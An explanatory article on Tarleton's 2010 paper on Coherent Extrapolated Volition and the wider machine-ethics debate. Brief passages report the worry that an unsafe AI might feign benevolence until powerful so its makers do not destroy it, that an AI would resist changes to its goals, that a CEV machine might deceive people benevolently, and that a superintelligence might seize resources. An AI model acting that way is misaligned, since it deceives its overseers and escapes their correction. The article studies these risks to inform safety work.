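# Nick Tarleton's 2010 paper on Coherent Extrapolated Volition and machine ethics

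## Machine ethics and the problem of a superintelligent machine's goals

Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), subtitled "A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics", is a report on what goals people should give an artificial intelligence (AI) that is at least as intelligent as they are. In the paper's abstract, Tarleton advises against programming any particular moral theory into such a machine and recommends instead building a system that works out what goals people would want it to have if they reflected on the question.

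Tarleton's abstract credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a text with the same main title. In the abstract, Tarleton presents the idea as a contribution to machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, and says he will compare it with the field's other methods. The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the report. MIRI lists it as a working paper by Tarleton alone, with no journal or conference.

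### Machine ethics in the 2000s

Work on ethics for partly autonomous machines grew quickly in the 2000s, under labels that included robot ethics, machine morals and "ethicALife" (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2013, *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*). The older field of computer ethics had dealt with what people do with computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) wanted to study what the machines themselves do, and how engineers might build some capacity for ethical decisions into them.

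They called a machine with that capacity an artificial moral agent, or AMA. The name is grander than the aim. Philosophers often require free will or consciousness of a moral agent; Allen and his co-authors put that question aside and asked only for machines that act as if they were moral agents. (Tarleton uses the term too. The abstract attributes it to "Wallach & Collin 2007", which looks like a slip for Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.)

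*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, describes the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft autopilot is an implicit agent because its designers cared about safety, but its software contains no ethics as such. An explicit agent uses ethical knowledge when it makes decisions. Most people in machine ethics hoped eventually to build explicit agents.

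Their reason was largely an engineering one. Hundreds of people, often from separate companies, contribute to a modern machine, and Allen and colleagues point out that perhaps none of them fully grasps how the whole will respond to something new. A credit card company's computer once flagged Colin Allen's card, and a fuel pump rejected it, because he was almost 2,000 miles from home and had made no purchases with it on the way. He explained this by telephone to a human agent, who removed the flag. Allen and colleagues admit that a tank of fuel is a small matter, but an automated medical system might one day refuse someone an operation.

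Researchers disagreed more about how to build an AMA. Tolmeijer and her co-authors trace the field's first broad classification of methods to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005), which divided them into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

In a top-down design, programmers encode an ethical theory and the machine uses it to rank its options. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best net consequences for everyone it affects, lends itself to this. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, worked out a version that counts only pleasure and displeasure. For each possible action the program computes

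$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum_{i} \text{intensity}_i \times \text{duration}_i \times \text{probability}_i$$

where *i* runs over the people affected, intensity goes from −2 to 2, and duration might be in days. The program then picks the action with the highest total. The arithmetic is trivial. Getting the inputs is hard, and so is deciding where to stop, since Allen and colleagues note that the consequences of any action run on essentially without limit. Other principles recommend incompatible actions, or none.

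A bottom-up design starts without an ethical theory, and the machine learns its standards from cases. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on examples of killing and letting die, each with its motives and consequences, and it then gave plausible judgments on new examples. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed mining the web for ordinary people's opinions, reasoning that most people behave ethically without studying ethics. These designs avoid the dispute over which theory is correct, but they reproduce any flaws in the examples, and a network like Guarini's doesn't explain its judgments.

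### The Andersons' medication reminder

Hybrids combine the two, and the Andersons built one of the clearest. In the dilemma they took from medical ethics, a competent adult patient has refused a treatment recommended by a health-care worker, who must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The top-down part is a set of three duties from an established list in biomedical ethics: to avoid harming the patient, to promote the patient's welfare and to respect the patient's autonomy. The list has no rule for resolving conflicts between these duties, and the Andersons left that for the machine to learn.

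Each action got a score on each duty, from −2 for the worst violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. These scores allowed only 18 possible cases in which one of the two actions was better than the other. The Andersons gave a learning program four of these cases with the answers they believed ethicists agreed on, and the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program searched for a rule that covered all the right examples and none of the wrong ones, and the rule it found also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any harm to the patient or a severe failure to promote the patient's welfare.

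They then applied the rule to EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. An overseer, most likely a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and the number of hours until that harm would occur, and does the same for the benefit the patient stands to lose. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the duty scores in favour of a reminder. It reminds the patient once the rule ranks reminding above staying silent. If the patient ignores the reminder and the scores keep rising, EthEl notifies the overseer.

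This is a reasonable but narrow proof of concept. It covers one type of dilemma and uses four training cases, and the Andersons took the right answers from a single book, assuming that bioethicists would agree with it. It matters more for Tarleton's question that people still do much of the work around EthEl. A doctor specifies how much is at stake, and the most drastic thing the machine can do is contact that doctor. If it gives too many reminders, someone can change its settings or take it away.

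### The assumption of limited power

Most of the field had machines like that in mind, and Allen and colleagues said so openly. They wrote that they were "not futurists" and were interested in the incremental steps that arise from present technology. They dismissed the idea that robots would enslave or exterminate people, arguing that humans have always adapted to their technological products. They describe one approach that would give a machine a "bounded morality", a set of constraints that keeps it inoffensive as long as every situation it meets fits what its designers predicted. This is a sensible goal for a driverless train or for EthEl.

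Some people were already writing about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed what motivations to give such an AI. Iva Smit, who later co-wrote *Why Machine Ethics?*, co-edited the volume containing Bostrom's paper. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which he submitted to a symposium on machine ethics, Hibbard called for a political movement to regulate the motives of superintelligent machines. Discussions of superintelligence and machine ethics therefore had some contact, but superintelligence remained a side topic in machine ethics, where the working examples were trains and care robots.

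Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) challenged the assumption directly in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, a three-page paper for a computing and philosophy conference at the University of Tokyo. They observed that machine ethics typically deals with agents whose autonomy lies between that of current machines and that of humans. It also assumes that people will develop these agents incrementally and that the agents will live within a human society. Both assumptions make the design problem much simpler, and the three authors granted that both describe the near future well. But they argued that neither need hold once a machine reaches or surpasses human level. Because such machines could have very large effects, the authors wanted the analysis done in advance.

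This claim is modest and hard to dispute as it stands. It includes no date, and it leaves open the possibility that the field's methods suit the field's machines. Under the two assumptions, a designer can get the machine's ethics somewhat wrong without doing great harm. If a machine has little power, its mistakes stay small. If people improve it step by step, they learn something from each mistake before the next version. If it works among people who are collectively stronger than it is, they can overrule it, as the agent on the telephone overruled the credit card computer.

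Allen and his co-authors allowed that incremental steps might eventually lead to "full-blown AI", and they could reply that engineers would learn what they needed along the way. The success of that reply depends on whether the last steps come slowly enough for anyone to correct them, and whether a machine's behaviour while it is weak is a good guide to how it will behave once it is strong.

### The Singularity Institute and its proposal

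The Singularity Institute doubted both. In its position statement, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965 for a process in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, then use the gain to find further improvements. The institute did research and education, ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and hosted visiting fellows. By its own account, it was too small to do all the research it thought necessary.

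The statement argued that the first AI able to do AI research as humans do might reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop safety measures. It said that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate and that diminishing returns could slow it, and it based the case for early work on the size of the stakes. It also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it and it would then never reach its goals. If so, good conduct in testing would be weak evidence of how the machine would act afterwards.

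They also did not expect the danger to come from malice. Human survival takes scarce resources, and a superintelligent machine might have other uses for them. Greater intelligence would not help by itself, at least as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses the word. The paper follows AI research in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A machine could have a great deal of that ability without being modest or honest.

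The outcome therefore depends heavily on the goals the machine starts with. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought engineers should also focus their work on goals, and they used Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, to explain why. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. They hoped engineers might similarly guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even when they cannot guarantee the outcome. They also expected most goals to last. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself should likewise decline changes that would turn it against its present goals. This would protect good initial goals, but it would also make mistakes in them very dangerous.

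The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as it improves itself. The term never became fully established in machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues left it out of the literature search for their 2020 survey because they considered it a label for purely theoretical work. They credited the term to Yampolskiy, although MIRI's list of papers includes Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* from 2001.

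Friendly AI still needed an account of which goals count as friendly. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed one, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Volition here means what people want, and extrapolating it means predicting what they would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or more time to think. For example, a diner who orders fish that has gone off would want something else if they knew. Coherence is agreement among different people's extrapolated wishes that is strong enough for the AI to act on. CEV therefore gives the machine a method for finding its goals rather than a list of goods or duties to serve, which is what Tarleton means by a "meta-level" approach in his subtitle.

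## Whether to program a moral theory or a way of finding goals

In the abstract, Tarleton gives the case against programming a moral theory in one parenthesis: the project "would face numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties". Yudkowsky's 2004 text, a 2009 paper that Tarleton co-wrote and Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 paper supply most of the details. Put together, they make an argument like this:

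1. A machine at least as intelligent as people may become so powerful that nobody can correct its goals afterwards.
2. Philosophers haven't agreed on a moral theory, and the known candidates all have implications that most people find unacceptable. A machine that followed one exactly would carry those implications out.
3. Even programmers who were certain of their theory would impose it on billions of people who reject it.
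4. A machine that worked out what people would want on reflection would depend much less on its makers' moral opinions.
5. Its makers should therefore program a way of finding goals, and no particular theory.

Only the conclusion and the two kinds of difficulty, philosophical and ethical, come from Tarleton's abstract. The rest is a reconstruction. The two difficulties are separate, because someone who proved utilitarianism would have solved the philosophical one but would still have no permission to enforce the theory on everyone else.

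### A machine told to maximize pleasure

Utilitarianism is an obvious candidate for a top-down design, but it is one of many conflicting theories that judge acts by their consequences. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, pointed out that these theories have numerous "free variables" on which intuitions conflict, such as whether to count pleasure or satisfied preferences, and whether to add up people's welfare or average it. A programmer has to answer these questions, which a human utilitarian can leave open.

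Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that gives people fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as its maker tells it. Like the superintelligence they fear, the genie is powerful enough to reach its goals in ways nobody expected, and it follows its instructions literally, without the common sense people use to fill gaps.

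Suppose the genie receives the Andersons' formula, which multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure and adds up the results. The formula is harmless when a person types in three possible actions. A superintelligence could choose among everything physically possible. It could push the probability close to 1 and the intensity to the maximum of 2, so over a period *T* the total would be about

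$$\text{total net pleasure} \approx 2 \times N \times T, \qquad N = \frac{R}{c}$$

where *N* is the number of minds, *R* the resources the machine controls and *c* the resources that each mind needs. The machine can raise the total by seizing more matter and by making each mind smaller. Human beings are expensive minds. Muehlhauser and Helm reach the same result without the algebra: the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

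Counting only human pleasure doesn't help much. According to the cited neuroscience, "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add pleasantness to sensations, which aren't pleasant in themselves. A machine could use drugs or surgery to make every sensation delightful. It could also rewire people to get maximum pleasure from one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground.

Other theories also go wrong. A machine that minimizes suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that maximizes satisfied desires would find that each person's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, and it might find it easier to change the desires than the world. CEV also aims to satisfy a kind of desire, so it avoids this problem only if the machine is guided by what people wish before it interferes with them.

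Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules work no better. If programmers add a rule from outside the machine's goals, the machine has a reason to remove it, or to build another machine without it. If they write "do not harm humans" into the goals, they have to define harm, and defining it in terms of pain runs into the same problem as defining pleasure. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems with a rule-based morality might even pose safety risks of their own.

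### How small an error is enough

A programmer might hope to repair the theory by adding whatever it left out. Yudkowsky had argued in 2004 that the list is too long. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that what people care about were a sum of separate components:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

Programmers who write ten commandments will, at best, roughly copy the first ten components. The machine would act wrongly wherever the copies were wrong, and it would give the other 235 components no weight. If it could gain a little on the ten by sacrificing everything else, it would. Yudkowsky granted that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, so the sum is only an illustration.

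Whether small errors in general lead to disaster is partly a mathematical question. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a formal model to show when an imperfectly aligned machine could cause a catastrophe, across many kinds of environment and alignment test. Catastrophes remain possible even in toy models where researchers can enforce strong guarantees. This supports the worry about small errors, but proving that a catastrophe is possible doesn't show how often one would happen.

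People also can't identify the missing components reliably by introspection. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph before they explained. Very few noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. One liked "her smile", although the woman he had chosen looked solemn. If people are this unreliable about a choice they made moments ago, a moral code written from introspection will contain mistakes.

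The case against direct programming is still incomplete. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they can't show that every theory would fail, and they name thirteen that they leave untested, including rule utilitarianism and virtue theories. They also rely on readers recoiling from the outcomes, which a determined hedonist need not do. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, an article on an ethics website, argues that the need for formality is useful because it forces people to discard intuitions that stand in the way of a coherent system. This answers the philosophical difficulty consistently but makes the ethical one worse, because the hedonist would be rebuilding everyone's world on a theory that nearly everyone finds repellent.

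Yudkowsky pressed the ethical difficulty hardest, complaining that everyone had four great moral principles to program into an AI and nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also noted that Americans had accepted segregated buses until recently, and expected later generations to be just as shocked by something in the present. A moral theory fixed now would preserve current mistakes, including those that the people who wrote it share with everyone around them.

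### What each method fixes in advance

CEV doesn't free its designers from decisions. It gives them different ones, as a comparison with the existing methods of machine ethics shows.

| Approach | What designers fix in advance | What the machine has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | A moral theory and the meaning of its terms | The action that scores best |
| Bottom-up | Examples, approved answers and a learning method | The general pattern behind the answers |
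| Hybrid, as in the Andersons' medication reminder | A list of duties, a scoring system and a few approved answers | How to settle conflicts between duties |
| CEV | Whose wishes count, how to idealize them and how much agreement is enough | The goals themselves |

A bottom-up design looks closest to CEV, since both take their moral content from people, but a bottom-up machine learns from what people do or approve of now. It may also learn the wrong lesson. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a well-known story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well on pictures it hadn't seen before, then failed on a new batch. The pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and those without were from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise shadows. A superintelligence would make this problem worse by creating situations unlike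 any in its training cases.

CEV partly answers this objection, because it is meant to correct for ignorance and bad reasoning in the people it studies. But programmers still have to specify the procedure, and a machine that reads a moral theory too literally could do the same with a definition of "what people would want on reflection". Muehlhauser and Helm recommend the approach but list among its open questions which method of extrapolation to use and how well an imperfect method would preserve human values. Unlike a fixed theory, though, a good procedure could discover its designers' moral mistakes.

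Tarleton's abstract cites "Wallach & Collin 2007" for the term "artificial moral agents", but it is unclear which of Wallach and Allen's works this means. The most likely candidate is "Wallach, Allen, and Smit 2008", an article on top-down and bottom-up designs that Shulman and colleagues had cited for the same term. Its publisher gave it a 2007 identifier, although Tarleton's citation would then omit Iva Smit. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* appeared after 2007, and Wallach is the only author of *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007). The choice between the article and the book matters little, since the book uses the same division into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

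### If no single agent takes control

On 13 February 2011, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky helped start, quoted a passage from a paper that Tarleton says he co-wrote. According to the passage, one superintelligent agent, usually called a singleton, will take control of the future. The abstract of the 2010 paper doesn't contain this premise and refers to "agents" in the plural. Muehlhauser and Helm write about a single AI, but only for simplicity. In a footnote, they allow that several AIs might become superintelligent at about the same time and compete for years or decades, with results that could be even harder to predict.

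The argument for CEV depends heavily on the premise that one machine will decide everything. That machine would need one set of goals acceptable to people who agree on very little, which is why CEV draws on the wishes of all humanity. With many machines of similar power, different communities could give theirs different goals and bargain over the rest. A programmer with an eccentric theory would control only one of these machines, and the others might contain the damage. *Positive Alignment* (2026) assumes a future like this, with a messy collection of actors who have many different goals, whereas CEV is a proposal for what a single superintelligence that shapes the future should optimize for.

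Without a singleton, the argument's best reason for seeking a single answer on behalf of everyone no longer applies, but its objection to crude theories still does. A pleasure maximizer that controlled one continent would be a disaster for that continent, and rivals strong enough to stop it might not care about the inhabitants.

A scenario with "many machines" may also turn out to involve very few. A guest whom Rodriguez interviewed argued that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything, and wanted democratic processes to choose their values. A few such systems would raise most of the same ethical difficulties as a singleton.

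The argument also assumes that the first very capable machine needs a complete set of goals. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, drops this assumption. It says CEV isn't meant for the first AI anyone builds, which should probably be a more limited machine that carries out particular tasks. On that view, programmers can build the limited machine first and choose between a theory and a procedure later.

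### The procedure is a moral choice too

The method of finding goals that Tarleton describes also depends on moral assumptions. Somebody has to decide whether animals, infants and future people count, and that a better-informed version of a person has authority over the actual one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, on which people also disagree. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes deciding what the target should be from finding out what people want. Even a perfect prediction of everybody's reflective wishes wouldn't show that a machine ought to act on them.

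Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that CEV isn't neutral: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His best defense of it is a comparison with the alternatives. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They would ignore advice to program a liberal morality, and they couldn't persuade an atheist American programmer to implement the Qur'an. Yudkowsky looked for advice that each side could give the other. His proposal, which he also followed himself, was that both should extrapolate what everyone in the world would want if they knew more.

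He had a similar answer to the question of who counts. The programmers should start with the people now alive and let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. That way, the programmers don't have to get the answer right on the first attempt.

The reply is good but doesn't fully work. Chimpanzees have no say in whether they are admitted, and the process could restrict membership as well as extend it. Yudkowsky accepted that a selfish majority might vote to exclude everyone else. The agreement between the programmers is also weaker than it looks, because each side accepts the procedure expecting it to vindicate its own beliefs. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of a man who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah, whose desires might converge once both learn that neither exists. Few believers would accept the procedure if it were described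 that way. Still, Yudkowsky shows that CEV is less partisan than a programmed theory, and that people who disagree have more reason to accept it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, starts from the fact that people disagree about morality. He shares Tarleton's doubts about programming one true moral theory. Even if someone found it, reasonable people would go on disagreeing, and a powerful machine that enforced it could become a means of domination. But he is also wary of idealized preferences, because a person can be fully informed, reason well and still want to hurt someone. CEV partly addresses this by also taking into account what people wish they were like, but that helps only with those who wish to be better.

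Gabriel's alternative is to look for fair principles that people can endorse for different reasons while keeping their own moral views. He considers three routes to them:

- People may already agree on some principles. Human rights are his main example, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them.
- They can ask what they would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device for choosing rules without knowing one's own beliefs or position in society.
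- They can combine their views through voting and public discussion.

In a footnote, Gabriel groups CEV with approaches that may need this last kind of decision, since a machine that predicts everyone's wishes still has to combine them.

Gabriel's proposal has a practical advantage over CEV because living people can read a list of principles and reject it. It also requires agreement only on how AI should behave, which is far less than agreement on the future of the world. But it isn't neutral either, since it assumes that people are free and equal, which the al-Qaeda programmers would dispute. The agreement may also be limited. Gabriel notes that people widely endorse rights against harm, but these give a machine little guidance on what to pursue, while rights to goods and services have less support. He also wants the process to cope with widespread moral error. Extrapolation was supposed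 to correct such error, but it isn't obvious how present-day consensus could.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) combines elements of both approaches. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes can't override. A CEV machine would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve of some benevolent deception, and the floor would prevent this. Yudkowsky considered adding a bill of rights in 2004 but refused, saying that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

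## How the extrapolation is meant to work and where it can fail

Yudkowsky's 2004 text describes an AI that extrapolates each person's wishes, looks for coherence among them, and acts where the coherence is strong enough, possibly after a human has checked the result. He called this the "initial dynamic", meaning the process the AI runs first. It may then replace itself, because people's extrapolated wishes might favour a different kind of AI, a constitution or no AI at all.

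In a passage quoted in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Tarleton writes that the intent is that "our volition be extrapolated once and acted on", and that the result could be a set of goals people would be willing to give a superintelligence.

### Predicting what each person would want

In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred asks for box A, unaware that the diamond he wants is in box B. The extrapolation only has to correct his belief about where the diamond is, so nearly everyone would agree that he really wants box B.

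The AI would also have to predict what people would want if they thought faster and better, and if they had the character they wish they had. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the killing out of his volition. It also leaves out any other desire Fred wouldn't want counted.

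People influence one another as they change, so the AI has to extrapolate them together. Yudkowsky imagined a detailed model of each mind. The AI would add knowledge to the model, let it think for a year, or see what its opinions were after fifty years of growing up. He proposed three measures of how far to trust the results, and called them ad hoc:

- **Spread** is uncertainty about what the person would want. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
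- **Muddle** is inner conflict. The person wouldn't want the banana if they had it, and would complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** is remoteness from the person's present wishes. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, they would need a lot of education and argument first. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

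Spread, muddle and distance all weaken the case for the AI to act, but they weaken the case for bringing something about much faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle get too high, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

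He didn't want people to treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people predict each other badly and like to meddle. But he thought a machine that could grant any wish needed different precautions, because warning Fred that his wish was fatal and then granting it anyway would hardly count as helping him.

### Whether an ideal self gives good advice

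Moral philosophers had already studied something close to this step. According to "ideal advisor" theories, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would advise them to pursue it. The theories use the ideal version's advice rather than its own desires because the two versions have different needs. For example, someone going to the cinema should look up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up.

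*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* tests CEV against four objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised in 1994. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so each person has many ideal selves, who may give conflicting advice. The second and third depend on the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can bias a person's experience of the next. The ideal self would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting another, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that remembering a life from a very different outlook would be enough to judge it fairly, and he thought the process might drive the ideal self mad. The fourth is that an ideal self used to a near-perfect existence might decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

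Tarleton replies that CEV has an easier job than these theories. A theory that defines what is good for people has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV only has to help an AI find out what is good for them with reasonable accuracy. Tarleton also suggests a specific design, adapted from Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, who start from different times and develop along different paths, and some of them form a parliament that votes and makes trades. The parliament combines the conflicting voices, and nobody has to forget anything because each member lives only one life.

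The parliament avoids the amnesia, but no member has lived all the lives, so none can compare them all, which the amnesia was meant to make possible. Tarleton concedes this, and also that the "better off dead" objection may still hold. Choosing the members is another problem. If most paths would drive the person mad, a random selection would produce a mad parliament, and to avoid that the designers would have to supply a standard of sanity.

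A comment under the article, posted under the name Eliezer and evidently by Yudkowsky, answers the "better off dead" objection differently. People typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, which makes their preferences inconsistent. An AI would have to remove that inconsistency anyway to get usable goals out of a human mind. The ideal self would then stop seeing the actual person's life as a terrible loss compared with its own, and could recognise that modest improvements would bring that person great joy.

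Yudkowsky had more trouble with the claim that some lives can be judged only from the inside. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he didn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He suggested that a person's current values should judge possible future experiences. That rules out heroin, but it could also rule out experiences that ought to change someone's mind. A man who has never wanted children might love being a father, and it isn't clear what makes his change of heart more trustworthy than the addict's. Yudkowsky admitted that he had moved this difficulty to another part of the problem without solving it.

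A sufficiently detailed model of a mind might itself be a person, whom the AI would create and then delete. Yudkowsky hoped in 2004 that the AI could predict a population without modelling individuals so closely. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. But he worried that a ban on sentient simulations might bias or prevent the predictions, perhaps even those about which simulations are sentient.

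### Looking for agreement

Next, the AI has to combine everyone's extrapolated wishes, but not by simple majority vote. Under Yudkowsky's rules, coherence increases with the number of people who agree and the strength of their wishes, and decreases with the number who disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Blocking coherence should be easier than creating it, and the AI should need more agreement to push humanity into one specific future than to keep it out of one.

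An invented example with 100 people shows how such rules might work. Give each extrapolated wish a strength *s* from 0 to 10 and a clarity *c* from 0 to 1, with lower clarity for more spread or muddle. The score of a policy is

$$C = \sum_{i\ \text{for}} s_i c_i \;-\; 2\sum_{j\ \text{against}} s_j c_j$$

and the AI acts if the score is at least 300. Yudkowsky gave no formula. All the numbers are illustrative, including the threshold and the double weight on opposition.

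| Policy | For | Against | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a deadly epidemic | 95 people, strength 8, clarity 1 | 5 people, strength 2, clarity 0.5 | 760 − 2 × 5 = 750 | Act |
| Merge all countries into one | 50 people, strength 5, clarity 0.8 | 50 people, strength 5, clarity 0.8 | 200 − 2 × 200 = −200 | Don't act |
| Flood a valley to make a boating lake | 60 people, strength 2, clarity 0.5 | 10 people, strength 9, clarity 1 | 60 − 2 × 90 = −120 | Don't act |

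The even split leaves the countries alone. A permanent ban on merging them would also score −200, so the AI wouldn't impose that either.

A majority vote would favor flooding the valley by 60 to 10, with 30 people indifferent. The ten opponents prevent this because they hold the valley sacred, while the other side only mildly wants a lake. These are extrapolated wishes, so the strength of the opponents' wishes already reflects what they would feel if they knew more. If their reverence had depended on a mistake about the valley's history, its strength might have dropped from 9 to 2. The score would then be 20, still far too low for the AI to act.

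The result is less secure if the majority has a good reason. Suppose the sixty need the lake for drinking water, so their strength is 8 and their clarity 0.9. The score is now 432 − 180 = 252, and the valley survives. If the designers had counted opposition once instead of twice, the score would be 342 and the AI would flood the valley. The outcome here depends on how much extra weight opposition gets, and Yudkowsky's rules favour giving it some but don't specify the amount.

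Yudkowsky also partly withdrew the rules later in the same text. If change needs very wide agreement, people may be unable to get rid of the programmers' first attempt, including its requirement to compromise. He therefore thought the procedure might have to let a strong enough win rewrite it entirely. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it weakens the protection for minorities, because a majority that couldn't flood the valley under the rules might be able to change them.

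### Whether people would agree

All this assumes that extrapolation brings people's wishes closer together. *A theory of appropriateness* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that humans share a moral core. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt, who worked on the open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI) project OpenCog, see no strong basis for expecting people's wishes to converge. They point out that equally intelligent people can have very different ethics because they had their experiences in a different order and may have started from different assumptions in childhood. If so, more thinking might drive some people further apart.

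Yudkowsky replied that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation is supposed to reduce all of these. He also expected mutual hatreds to cancel out, such as those between some Indians and some Pakistanis, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, would add up. This works best between groups of similar size. If ninety people hate the other ten, most of the hatred remains, and the ten have to rely on the strength of their objections.

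CEV doesn't need people to agree about everything. In Arbital's example, people all want to avoid being turned into paperclips by a runaway AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from that and let them choose their own toppings. If people agreed on nothing, Yudkowsky was willing to accept that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and he insisted that the AI mustn't force an answer.

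This is a good reply to the fear that CEV would invent a consensus. But the AI might do nothing on the most divisive questions, which would limit what CEV could achieve and favour whoever benefits from the way things already are. Someone who regards factory farming as an atrocity, for example, won't be satisfied with an AI that treats it as a matter of taste.

Arbital expects a minority with strong feelings to be able to protect animals, because members of Bostrom's parliament can spend most of their limited influence on the issues they care about most. But Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in the parliament's original rules. They settle what each member can expect if negotiations fail by giving everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If any other dictator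 would create heaven for all, an ordinary person's expected value from failed negotiations is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

Getting nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better, so ordinary members would do well to give the 1% the whole future in exchange for a promise not to create hell. In a 2023 note on the page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point. Designers would have to choose another starting point, which would affect how much each group could demand.

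Goertzel and Pitt discuss two other ways to combine people's values. One of them, Goertzel's Coherent Aggregated Volition, leaves out some of the extrapolation and looks for a compact, consistent set of values close to those people hold collectively. They imagine Bob, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be nonviolent. CEV would exclude the desire to kill because Bob wishes to be better. Goertzel's method would exclude it because hardly anyone else shares it and it fits badly with humanity's other values. Goertzel's method is simpler, but it offers less protection when a bad desire is popular. If most people wanted to kill Martians but also wished they were less violent, CEV would have a clearer reason to exclude that desire.

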